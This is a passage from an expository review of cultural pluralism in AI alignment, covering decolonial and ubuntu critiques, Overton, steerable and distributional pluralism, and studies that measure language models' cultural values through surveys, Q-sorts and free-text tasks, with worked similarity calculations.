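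*Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023) applies this kind of criticism to the training that gives language models their values. Varshney, an IBM researcher who describes himself as an American Hindu, argues that a company practises a form of coloniality if it treats its own ethics as correct for everyone. He asks who is being helped and who is being spared harm by goals that seem impossible to oppose, such as "helpful" and "harmless". The pharmacist's parents might think it harmful to advise her to marry, while she might think it harmful to be advised to obey them.

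His alternative draws on a Hindu distinction between duties that everyone shares, such as telling the truth and not harming living things, and *viśeṣa-dharma*, what is right for a particular person in a particular situation. A soldier who believes in not harming others may still kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor who values truth may still lie to protect a patient from shock.

According to Varshney, Hindus have often worked out such duties by comparing their situation with a similar one in a story, such as a dilemma between a father and son in one of the epics. But the choice of story can decide the answer. In the *Mahabharata*, Savitri keeps to her choice of husband after her father asks her to choose again, while in the *Ramayana*, Rama gives up a throne and goes into exile so that his father can keep a promise. A system that offered the pharmacist one of these stories would favor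 one answer almost as clearly as if it had given her a rule.

Varshney sets four requirements for decolonial alignment:

- Application developers must be able to adjust a model to their users' norms and to local regulations.
- Values should come from the communities that will use the model.
- It should be possible to express values in forms other than commands.
- The methods must be cheap and accessible enough for those communities to use.

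He explains the last requirement with another story from the *Mahabharata*. Ekalavya, a tribal youth, teaches himself archery in front of a statue of a royal instructor who had refused to teach him. When the instructor finds out, he demands Ekalavya's right thumb as his fee, and Ekalavya can no longer use what he has learned. In the same way, free access to a model is of little use to a community that can't afford the computers needed to adapt it.

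Varshney anticipates the objection that his approach would leave AI systems with no notion of right and wrong. He replies that such worries are paternalistic and that rejecting them is part of decolonisation. This doesn't answer the objection, because a community could use the same freedom to build a system that helped parents control their adult children. A better reply is that the duties everyone shares, such as not harming others, could limit what a community may build. But the examples of the soldier and the doctor show that a particular duty can override a shared one, so someone would still have to decide when it does.

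In a 2020 paper, the technologist Sabelo Mhlambi argued that AI inherited a Western view of people as separate, rational individuals, and he proposed ubuntu as an alternative. Gabriel, who cites him, summarises this southern African philosophy as the idea that "a person is a person through other persons". On this view, the pharmacist's marriage concerns her parents as well as her, but the parents' standing as persons also depends on how they treat her. An adviser who thought this way might first look for a relative who could bring the two sides together. That could be wise if the parents are only disappointed, but dangerous if they are violent.

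Jason Edward Lewis and other Indigenous scholars and artists have argued that AI research relies on too narrow an idea of intelligence. In a 2018 essay drawing on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, Lewis and three co-authors asked whether people could treat AI systems as kin, with obligations on both sides, rather than as tools. If intelligence includes good conduct, as the Chewa concept of *nzelu* does in Serpell's account, developers can't build an intelligent system first and add the values later.

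Gabriel doubts that developers can add any values they like at the end of development, because the training method may already favour some moralities over others. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to earn as much reward as possible over time, which resembles a moral theory on which people should produce as much good as possible. He thinks it may be harder to make such a system reliably respect rights, or act on reasons that others could accept.

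### Dissenters within a culture

Letting each community supply its own values assumes that someone can speak for it. In a 1997 essay, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that governments can harm women by granting special rights to minority cultures. Many cultural rules concern marriage, children and the home, and these rules affect women most. Yet the people who speak for a group are often its older men. If a developer asked such men how the system should advise the pharmacist, they would probably agree with her father.

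Varshney faces this problem in his own tradition. Some critics say that liberal Hindus who portray Hinduism as tolerant ignore the oppression of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy, and patriarchal texts such as the *Manusmriti*. He cites another writer's reply that people can now separate Hinduism from caste and gender hierarchy. He acknowledges that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify hostility to Muslims. If the pharmacist is Hindu and her fiancé Muslim, people could invoke local values against both of them.

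Surveying everyone instead of asking leaders would only partly help. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that a model may reproduce what seems to be a country's dominant norm and overlook substantial disagreement there. People who have had few opportunities may also be more easily reconciled to having little, a point Gabriel cites from the economist Amartya Sen. Women who tell a survey that daughters should obey may therefore have given up hoping for anything else. But an outsider could use this argument to dismiss any answer they disliked. The argument is stronger if women change their minds after gaining an income or a safe place to live.

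The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri objected that Okin judged other women's traditions from outside and with too little knowledge of them. Dissenters also often find support in their own tradition. Varshney mentions B. R. Ambedkar, a champion of Dalit rights, among those who wrote critical readings of the *Bhagavad Gita*. An AI system that treated freedom as a Western idea would hide such people from the pharmacist.

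The political theorist Chandran Kukathas gave a different reply. He argued that groups may live by their own rules as long as members are free to leave. Okin answered that the women who most need to leave often find it hardest. The pharmacist could support herself through her profession, but leaving might still cut her off from her parents, her siblings and most of her other relatives and friends.

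Okin's worry applies less directly to an AI system than to a government. A government that gives a community its own marriage law has to decide who represents the community, whereas a system advising one adult can ask her what she believes and what she fears. The worry still applies when the system has to answer without knowing this, or when the company sets one default for a whole country.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

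A developer who wants to include dissenters still has to decide what that means. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three targets. To compare them, suppose 70% of a population think the pharmacist should wait for her parents' blessing and 30% think she should marry now.

**Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A developer could survey people, group their answers, and ask a second sample of people which ones are reasonable.

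With 30% support, the minority view would pass any sensible threshold, so the reply would include both views. It wouldn't have to give them equal space, and it could state how common each is. If the threshold were too low, the reply could make a fringe view look respectable.

**Steerable pluralism** means that a system answers faithfully from a particular perspective when asked. If the pharmacist asked how someone who puts family duty first would see her situation, the system would reason from that value. The developer has to decide which perspectives to allow and check the answers with people who hold those perspectives. This is harder when the perspective belongs to a group, because its members may disagree. A system asked to answer "as an Indian" could easily produce a stereotype.

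**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as the population gives it. Asked the pharmacist's question 100 times, the system would say "wait" about 70 times and "marry" about 30 times. The developer needs a defined population and good data on its answers. The method suits a researcher who wants to test a survey on simulated people, but it would make the advice any one person gets depend on chance.

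The table shows what would happen if 100 people from this population asked the question. For comparison, the top row shows a system that always gives the majority's answer.

| Target | What the 100 people receive | How many receive their own view |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 100 replies saying "wait" | 70 |
| Overton | 100 replies giving both views | 100, alongside the opposing view |
| Steerable | "Wait" or "marry", depending on the perspective each person asks for | 100, if all ask for their own perspective |
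| Distributional | About 70 replies saying "wait" and 30 saying "marry", at random | About 58 |

The 58 comes from adding 70% of the 70 people who favour waiting (49) to 30% of the 30 who favour marrying (9). The distributional system therefore matches fewer people's views than one that ignores the minority. A steerable system could also give 70 replies of one kind and 30 of the other, but each person would get the kind they had asked for.

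The targets conflict because a system that puts both views in every reply can't also say only "wait" 70% of the time. Someone who asks for a single perspective wants the others left out, at least for that reply. A distributional system would repeat, in about 2 of every 100 replies, a harmful view held by 2% of people, unless its developer filtered it out. For personal advice, it is probably best to give the range of views by default and a single perspective on request.

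Preference training and similar methods seem to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after such training. On multiple-choice questions about opinions and personality, the trained versions were nearly always further from the distribution of human answers. For example, the distance between Google's Gemma 7B and Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. These are older, mostly small models, and the questions don't measure how well a model sets out several views in one reply.

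Wu and Bodhwani use an invented example to show that a system can also match a population as a whole while getting every group in it wrong. In the pharmacist's case, suppose half the population is old and half is young, and 90% of the old and 50% of the young say she should wait. The overall figure is 70%. A system that swapped the two groups' figures would still produce 70% overall but would be wrong by 40 percentage points about each group.

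Researchers have neglected Overton pluralism, the target that seems best for advice. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that clearly stated both a kind of pluralism and whose views they used as the standard. Some papers counted more than once, giving 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and only 4 for Overton. None of the four looked at the range of views within particular countries or social groups, which a developer would need to know to advise the pharmacist.

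### Culture at every scale

Dividing a population into old and young still leaves differences within each group. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, compare culture to a fractal, a shape that shows new detail however closely one looks. India contains many regions and religions, a city contains many neighbourhoods, and members of one family may disagree. Collecting more data would therefore never make a system match a culture completely. They also say that AI systems distort culture much as a flat map distorts the globe.

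Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh recommend choosing a specific context. *Taming Cultural Fractals*, a shorter version of their argument, gives Indonesian business culture and Vietnamese family dynamics as examples. They think a system should aim to handle social situations about as well as people do, since people manage without knowing everything about their own culture. The system also has to respond to what each user says and implies, so they regard cultural alignment as something that succeeds or fails in a particular conversation rather than a fixed property of a model.

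The fractal argument also applies to their own examples, because a farming family in the Mekong Delta and a banker's family in Hanoi may settle a quarrel about marriage differently. If culture varies at every scale, no context is small enough to be uniform. But a developer can stop adding detail when more of it would no longer change the advice. For the pharmacist, a more detailed account of Hyderabad's customs would probably matter less than whether her parents have ever changed their minds, whether she depends on them for money, and whether she is afraid of them, all of which the system could learn by asking her.

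## Opinion surveys put to language models

Most researchers who want to know whose values a language model reflects give it survey questions that people in many countries have already answered, then see whose answers the model's are closest to. This is faster than reading the model's advice one conversation at a time. The method tests for distributional pluralism, in which a system gives each answer as often as a population does.

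### From a questionnaire to a distance

A country's answers to a multiple-choice question form a distribution, the share of respondents who chose each option. A researcher can get a distribution from a model by asking it the question many times and counting the answers, or by reading off the probabilities it assigns to "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next word. A model that assigns 40% to "A" would answer "A" in about 40 runs out of 100.

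Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the second method at the AI company Anthropic in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their question set, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The questions include whether men make better business executives than women and whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

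For each question, they calculate the similarity between the model and a country as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, and then average over the questions. To find the distance between two distributions P and Q, one first takes their midpoint M, which is the average of the two shares for each option. One then measures how far P and Q each are from M, averages the two results and takes the square root:

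JS(P, Q) = √[ ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) ]

The sums run over the options. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no option in common.

Suppose that a question has three options, and that two countries and a model answer as follows.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Country B | 10% | 20% | 70% |
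| Model | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The midpoint between country A and the model is 55%, 20% and 25%. Country A's sum is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.55) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or 0.111, and the model's is 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.55) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25), or 0.087. Option 2 adds nothing because its share is the same in both. The average of the two sums is 0.099, and its square root is 0.32, so the similarity between country A and the model is 0.68. By symmetry, the similarity between country B and the model is also 0.68. The similarity between the two countries is only 0.40.

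The model's answers are the exact average of the two countries' answers. A researcher who pooled the two populations would give it a perfect score of 1, although it chooses option 1 far less often than people in A do and option 3 far less often than people in B do. Averaging the two similarity scores also hides the problem, so a researcher would need the separate scores to distinguish this model from one that copied country A. The copy would score 1 with A and 0.40 with B, for an average of 0.70, almost the same as the compromise model's 0.68.

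Comparing average answers would be even worse. If the options are numbered 1 to 3, the model's average answer is 2, and so is the average in a country where everyone chooses option 2, yet the Jensen-Shannon similarity between the two distributions is only 0.22. But this measure ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country agrees strongly with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" gets the same score as one that always answers "disagree strongly".

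### The first results

Anthropic had trained its model mostly on English text, with human feedback that came mostly from North Americans. It had also trained the model on a short list of written principles, some of which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States. When Durmus and colleagues asked the model the questions as the pollsters had written them, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

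The model's answers were closest to those of Americans but still did not match them well. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41.2% of Americans chose the economy, as did 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians.

The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Over the whole question set, its answers moved towards those of the named country. When the questions named Russia, for example, the answers were closer to Russia's than to any other country's. On single questions, however, the model could overshoot badly. About 31% of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time when the question named no country and 73.9% of the time when it named Russia. Its explanation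 cited Russians' conservative views and Orthodox Christianity, although 42.1% of Russians had called such sex acceptable.

Changing the language had much less effect. When the researchers asked the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak that language. One question asked whether the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. Asked in Turkish, the model favored free speech, while 57% of Turkish respondents said the government should have this power. Asked in English how a Turkish person would answer, the model gave the same answer as the Turkish majority. It had evidently learned something about Turkish opinion, but asking the question in Turkish was not enough to make its answer reflect that.

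Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, compared models with people on psychological measures as well. On cognitive tasks, the models performed most like people from WEIRD societies, and the resemblance was weaker for populations further from these societies, with a correlation of −0.70. Distance from Western societies therefore accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance (0.70² = 0.49). Atari and colleagues also describe the models' answers as an outlier compared with data from people around the world. The two results are compatible because even the people most similar to a model may differ greatly from it.

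### Results from 2025 and 2026

GPT-5's results in *The American Ghost in the Machine* show that a Western default persists in newer systems. Some models instead barely distinguish between countries.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers for many countries with measured values on six cultural dimensions. The countries' measured values were spread out, but the models' answers for them clustered near the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension. Scoring models only by their distance from a country's values favors such answers, because the middle is never very far from any country. The study therefore also considers how far a model's answers for a country depart from the global average, so that a model gets less credit for staying in the middle.

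In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia asked five models questions from the World Values Survey. They checked how close the answers were to those of Western countries and whether any answers conflicted with human rights. A model could move closer to a country's average but conflict with human rights, for example by agreeing that men have more right to a job than women.

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, built a larger test around the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right. The scenarios cover 24 articles of the declaration, with a minor and a severe restriction of each in three settings: normal times, civil unrest and a natural disaster. They translated the scenarios into seven other languages and gave them to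 eleven models between June and October 2025. Each model wrote a paragraph about each scenario, and GPT-4.1 rated the paragraph from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. The older GPT-3.5 varied the most across languages, from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. Scores differed most between models in Zulu, from 1.74 for a Claude model to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5.

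These scores do not show that the models were reflecting Chinese or Indian opinion, because nobody asked Chinese or Hindi speakers about the scenarios. Translation may have caused part of the difference. A program translated the scenarios from English and the models' answers back into English, and a slightly softer word for "detain" could make a restriction sound milder. Samway and colleagues translated the scenarios back into English and found that their meaning stayed close to the original, though they advise caution about Zulu. If the differences are real, two people in Delhi could get different advice about the same curfew because one writes in English and the other in Hindi. That would be a fault whether or not one believes rights are universal, since the two people may have the same values.

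The models were also generally more willing to accept limits on economic, social and cultural rights than on political and civil ones. However, the rights they were most willing to limit included education, property and freedom of movement, and the study classes the last two as civil and political. They were least willing to limit freedom from torture and the presumption of innocence. This resembles the pattern of support for human rights that Gabriel describes.

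A single instruction could affect the answers more than all of this. Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 by default, but close to the maximum of 5 when an instruction described it as a staunch defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 2.4 with the same instruction.

### When the format changes the answer

A survey score is useful only if it stays roughly the same when a researcher makes harmless changes to the survey, but several studies suggest that it often doesn't.

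Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire of 62 agree-or-disagree statements. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of its options. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose, and their answers also depended on how they were forced and on the exact wording. Their answers changed again when they could write freely, as they do for ordinary users.

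In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the effect of question format on models' answers with the differences between countries. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, so that "not at all important" came first instead of "very important", and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of the 15 countries in the data had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the changes in format often had a larger effect than that.

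The comparison is striking partly because national averages differ little, since they hide most of the disagreement between people. On a four-point question, a difference of 0.114 is about a third of the gap between neighbouring answers. The study didn't test the altered questions on people, whose answers can also depend on the order of the options. The result still matters for anyone who ranks countries by their closeness to a model, because the ranking depends on differences of about this size.

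To look for preferences that a model might not state, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. They then asked the models which letter they preferred in each of 600 pairs. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on the choice between long-term and short-term letters (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), but almost none on the choice between letters that differed in respect for hierarchy (0.015). Preferences also changed when the prompt described the model as a job applicant or a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

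Some of these changes are substantive. A hiring manager wants someone who will stay, while an applicant wants to get the job, so they could reasonably prefer different letters. Reversing the order of the options is a cleaner test, because the order is not a reason to change one's mind about religion.

In earlier research by Mazeika and others, GPT-4o had to choose between saving lives in one country and saving lives in another. Its choices implied that it valued Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and Chinese lives above American ones. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included it.

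Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the question produced the ranking. It could also be that the model has learned to give the polite answer when it can, and the forced choice reveals an underlying bias. The two scales alone can't settle which is right. It would help to have the model allocate something scarce, such as a limited supply of vaccine, and see whether the same countries do well. If they didn't, the ranking would be of little practical interest.

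Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. They grouped 65 countries by all six of Hofstede's dimensions and then by smaller sets. Groups based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping hardly better than chance. This was true of both the models' answers and the human data, so it is mainly a reason not to judge any culture or model by one trait, rather than a defect of the models.

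In the researchers' last and seemingly most damaging result, models told to answer as people from a given country gave answers that were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. A prompt with worked examples cut this ratio to 1.94. Part of the gap may come from comparing a single respondent with a national average. At the setting the researchers used, a model picks one option for each question, whereas a national average lies between the options. Any single Nigerian's answers would also be some way from the Nigerian average.

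How a person sets up a conversation may matter as much as the format of a question. In *Rethinking AI cultural alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlík and Barez (2025) report a case study in which GPT-4o's cultural alignment depended on how people structured their interaction with it. They also argue that people express different values with different systems. A manager who expects deference from junior staff may want a coding assistant to contradict her bluntly, and a survey of her general values would not show this. They therefore suggest asking people which values matter to them in a particular system before trying to align it. They acknowledge that the case study is limited to one cultural theory, one model and one task.

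### Findings that survive

Khan and colleagues write that their results do not make such surveys fundamentally invalid. They measured how far a model's answers shift, not whether the country it most resembles changes. A model's general leaning can stay the same even if many individual answers change. For example, if rewording flips ten of 62 answers, five in each direction, the total stays the same.

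Political leanings seem to follow a similar pattern. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Rozado in which models leaned in the same political direction across different questionnaires. This is compatible with Röttger and colleagues' result, which concerns how individual answers change, but it doesn't show that models would have the same leaning in free writing.

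The Western default is the best-supported cultural finding, because researchers have found it with different questions, models and measures. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) also averaged most of its models' answers over ten wordings. According to Khan and colleagues, it found that GPT models consistently leaned towards self-expression, while their position between traditional and secular values varied considerably. The lean towards self-expression is probably real, but it is much less certain that GPT models are secular.

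This default does not hold for every question, however. Johnson developed a benchmark that averages a model's answers over groups of paraphrases and corrects for its tendency to favour particular answer words. She tested PaLM, a Google model from 2022, and found that its answers on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands. One question about one old model proves little, but it shows why a model's general leaning can't predict its answer to a particular question.

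It is also well established that naming a country changes the answers. This often helps. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment*, it improved the match for 71.0% of countries with GPT-4o. But it can also produce a caricature, as in the Russian example.

Small differences in similarity scores are not reliable. If a model's similarity to Brazil is 0.02 higher than its similarity to Mexico, and reversing the order of the answer options moves the scores by more than that, researchers can't tell from the survey which country the model is closer to. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their methods before running a test, so that they can't choose the format that gives the most interesting result. They also recommend that others try to disprove the finding.

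### Ranking values against one another

Most people agree that honesty, loyalty and freedom are all important, but they differ in which they would give up first. A survey that asks about each value separately can miss this difference. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a Q-sort, a method from psychology in which people sort statements into columns of fixed size.

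The study's 35 participants, who lived in 22 countries and spoke 17 native languages, sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns. Only eight statements could go into the highest column and eight into the lowest, while the middle one held 28. Factor analysis grouped people who had sorted the statements in similar ways and found three viewpoints, which the researchers called Empathic Protection (22 typical members), Civic Decency (8), and Liberty and Accountability (5).

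Twelve models, including some as recent as GPT-5.2, ranked the same 140 statements, and a program divided each ranking into the nine columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random its output is, for a total of 240 sorts.

None of the models closely matched any of the three human viewpoints. The median correlation between a model's average sort and its best-matching viewpoint was 0.143, and the highest was 0.332. Newer models did not reliably do better.

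Zheng and colleagues put more weight on a second comparison. They drew one map of the statements for the human viewpoints and one for each model, then measured how well each model's map fitted the human one, where 1 is a perfect fit. GPT-5.1 fitted best, at 0.372, although its repeated sorts agreed only moderately with one another (0.473). Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the statements almost identically each time (0.997), but its fit was 0.065.

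This comparison is hard to interpret because the human map comes from differences between viewpoints, while a model's map comes from differences between its own repeated sorts. Two Qwen models each gave the same sort every time, so they had no differences to map and got no score. A model that reproduced one of the human viewpoints on every run would also get no score. The simpler comparison of average sorts doesn't have this problem, and its results are poor enough to support the main conclusion.

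The Q-sort forces choices, so a model can't call everything important or give 140 neutral answers, as it could in an ordinary survey. These forced choices produced the ranking of nationalities. The human participants faced the same constraint, so the comparison is at least fair. But wording remains a serious problem. When Zheng and colleagues rephrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average sorts under the two wordings correlated at only 0.099 at one temperature and 0.302 at the other.

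The study also provides no evidence about particular cultures, because it pools its 35 people into one reference group. Researchers would need separate groups in, say, Nigeria and Japan to find out whose priorities a model reflects.

### Measuring cultural intelligence

A model can share a country's values and still be of little use there if it doesn't know local customs, such as how people greet a professor. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a wider set of abilities and treats values as only one topic among others such as food, festivals, history and manners. The Google researchers define intelligence as the capacity to act effectively as circumstances change, which is close to the definition of it as skill in reaching goals. But they also require responses to respect local norms, so their idea has something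 in common with *nzelu*.

They divide cultural intelligence into three capabilities:

- **Sensing** is noticing that culture matters to a question. It doesn't for the boiling point of water, but it does for a typical breakfast.
- **Scoping** is working out which culture is relevant. A question about tipping a driver in Manhattan settles this. A question about whether to finish the food on one's plate doesn't, so the system should ask or explain that customs differ.
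- **Fluency** is giving a good answer once the culture is known. The answer has to be accurate, reflect variety within the culture and suit the occasion. A description of breakfast in India, for instance, should mention more than one region.

Each capability has several testable indicators. Researchers can look up the answers for some, such as the rituals at a Christian wedding in Kerala. Others need people to judge whether a reply is appropriate, and Dev and colleagues warn that raters from a dominant group may approve of answers that others in the country would find wrong. Dev and colleagues also want researchers to combine direct questions with more natural requests, where the system has to notice an unstated point of etiquette.

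The framework would help diagnose failures, because a single similarity score can't distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure of scoping. The Anthropic model that gave different answers when asked about Turkey than when asked in Turkish seems to have had some relevant knowledge but failed at scoping.

Dev and colleagues propose measures but report no scores for any model, so nobody yet knows whether the three capabilities are separate in practice. Their examples also show how an answer key could reward stereotypes. In one, a user asks about disagreeing with their boss, and a good system would ask for context, then recommend open debate to someone in a Dutch firm and an indirect approach to someone in a Japanese one. That advice may not suit every Japanese workplace, since a software start-up in Osaka may work quite differently from a ministry in Tokyo.

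Dev and colleagues also recognise that a test that rewards a system for following dominant norms could work against dissenters. They think writing the norms down would let developers override harmful ones. Developers would still have to decide which norms are harmful, but their decisions would be visible.

### From answers to advice

A model that answers a survey as a typical Indian would might agree that children should respect their parents, but still advise the pharmacist in Hyderabad to set firm boundaries and see a therapist. Useful advice depends on which options the model mentions, which facts it asks about and how it phrases an unwelcome point. Multiple-choice answers don't show any of these.

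The available evidence suggests that the gap between survey answers and behaviour is large. Samway and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shen and others, which found that the values models stated correlated only weakly with their actions in situations where those values mattered. In their own research, Samway and colleagues asked four people to judge 20 of the human-rights scenarios. None of the eleven models differed significantly from the people when answering with a number from 1 to 5, but nine did when writing a paragraph, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions more than the people had. Four people are too few to represent anyone else's values, but the models' apparent agreement with them depended on the answer format.

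Orlowski and colleagues recommend studying real conversations instead, by collecting feedback from users in different cultural groups and observing how people use a system in daily life. This is slower than a survey, and the results are harder to compare across countries. It can also miss rare but serious cases, which a researcher can deliberately include in a questionnaire.

Surveys are even less informative about AI systems that act for people. A person who tells a pollster that family comes first may find out how much they mean it when a brother asks for a loan, but a model gives up nothing by choosing an answer. If a company uses a model to screen job applicants in Lagos, the model's stated views on fairness matter less than which applicants it rejects. The company can check whether cultural cues affect those rejections only by comparing the model's decisions on applications that differ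 only in those cues.

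## What language models write and how it affects the people who use them

People ask language models for wedding speeches or advice about a brother's debts, and writing these takes a different skill from choosing an answer from a list. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found that eight models were better at choosing correct answers about the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria, than at writing about Igbo culture.

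Free text can't be scored against an answer key, so researchers have instead compared how much texts vary, which countries they mention, and how people's writing changes when a model helps them write.

### Morals drawn from the same stories

*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) compared the morals that people and models draw from the same stories. Wu and Piper took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and machine-translated each summary into 14 languages, including Arabic, Hebrew, Hungarian, Japanese and Portuguese. For each of the 196 texts, three people who knew the language and lived in a matching region wrote a moral. Seven models did the same task, told to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

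As in the study of metaphors, a program scored how similar each pair of morals was in meaning, with 1 being identical. Morals that two people wrote for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. When both people wrote in the same language, the average was only 0.011 higher, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Nearly all the variety in the human morals therefore came from differences between individuals rather than between cultures.

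The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to those of individual people than people's morals were to one another. This may only show that the models' morals were average, like survey answers near the middle of the scale. Both models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of its 14 morals. Two of the small models produced morals that varied more than people's but also matched them poorly, so the variety probably came from mistakes.

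Wu and Piper call this cultural flattening, but their design can't quite show that. It compares one model with hundreds of people, and one person who wrote all 14 morals would also repeat herself. Each model wrote only one moral per text, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o's Hungarian and Japanese morals differ more than two of its Hungarian ones would. The loss of variety is still real. A publisher who used GPT-4o to write discussion notes for 14 countries would send much the same notes to all of them, while notes written by 14 local teachers would have varied more.

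The models' morals also expressed safer values. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o label each moral with any of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values it expressed, which include security, benevolence, power and hedonism. GPT-4o found none of the ten in 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the models'. When Gemini did the labelling, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but both labellers found at least one value more often in the models' morals. With either labeller, the models over-represented common values such as security and benevolence, and under-represented rarer ones such as power and hedonism.

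In a survey with more than 2,100 comparisons, readers slightly preferred morals written by people from their own culture to those written by people from elsewhere, but they consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to both. This suggests that preference training may not make models more varied. If raters from 14 countries all choose the polished, general answer, training on their choices will produce more answers like it.

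*Argument Collapse* (2026) found a similar narrowing in opinion essays by five models, so the repetition can't come from a single one. It compared their essays with those people had written on the same questions for two American publications. In the shorter set, from the *New York Times*, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. A typical model produced about half of the distinct arguments people had made, and often missed the narrower ones that depended on a particular situation. The newspaper's editors presumably chose contributors who would disagree, which makes the human figure higher than it would be for ordinary letter-writers, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

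### Which country a model writes about

Questions that don't name a place can also show which places a model tends to write about. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions, such as which values shape family life, and told the model to choose a place and answer briefly. Versions in 24 languages brought the total to 31,680 questions, which they put to eight models. Another model identified the places in each answer, with 98% accuracy on a sample of 264.

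Most answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. The share ranged from 43% for Command-R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. It was generally higher for languages with little text online, reaching 83% for Assamese, compared with 31% for English.

Japan was the most mentioned foreign country, with 13,261 mentions to the United States' 9,518. Five models mentioned Japan more often, two the United States, and Gemini mentioned both equally. The result surprised the researchers because earlier studies had mostly found a lean towards the West.

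The title overstates the result, however. The United States can't count as foreign when the question is in English, and English questions alone produced 2,893 of the mentions of Japan. In the 22 languages for which both countries are foreign, Japan's lead over the United States shrinks from 39% to 18%, and each country is mentioned more often than the other in 11 languages. Even so, the models mentioned Japan about 27 times per 100 answers in English, nearly as often as all the countries where English is official combined.

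Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also found that the first clear signs of the preference appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of good answers, and not during the earlier training on general text. 吳 (2026), in *AI也沉迷動漫？*, a Taiwanese news report on the study, adds that models mentioned a wider range of countries before this stage. Afterwards they mentioned Japan and the United States more and most other countries less. One possible reason is that the people who write example answers choose Japan when they want a culture that is distinctive, familiar and uncontroversial. Consistent with this, Japan fell to third or fourth place when the questions were about politics or history.

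No people answered these questions, so it isn't clear whether people in Madrid or Moscow would choose more evenly if they had to name a place. The country a model names also doesn't show whose values its answer expresses, since a model can describe Japanese family life from an American point of view.

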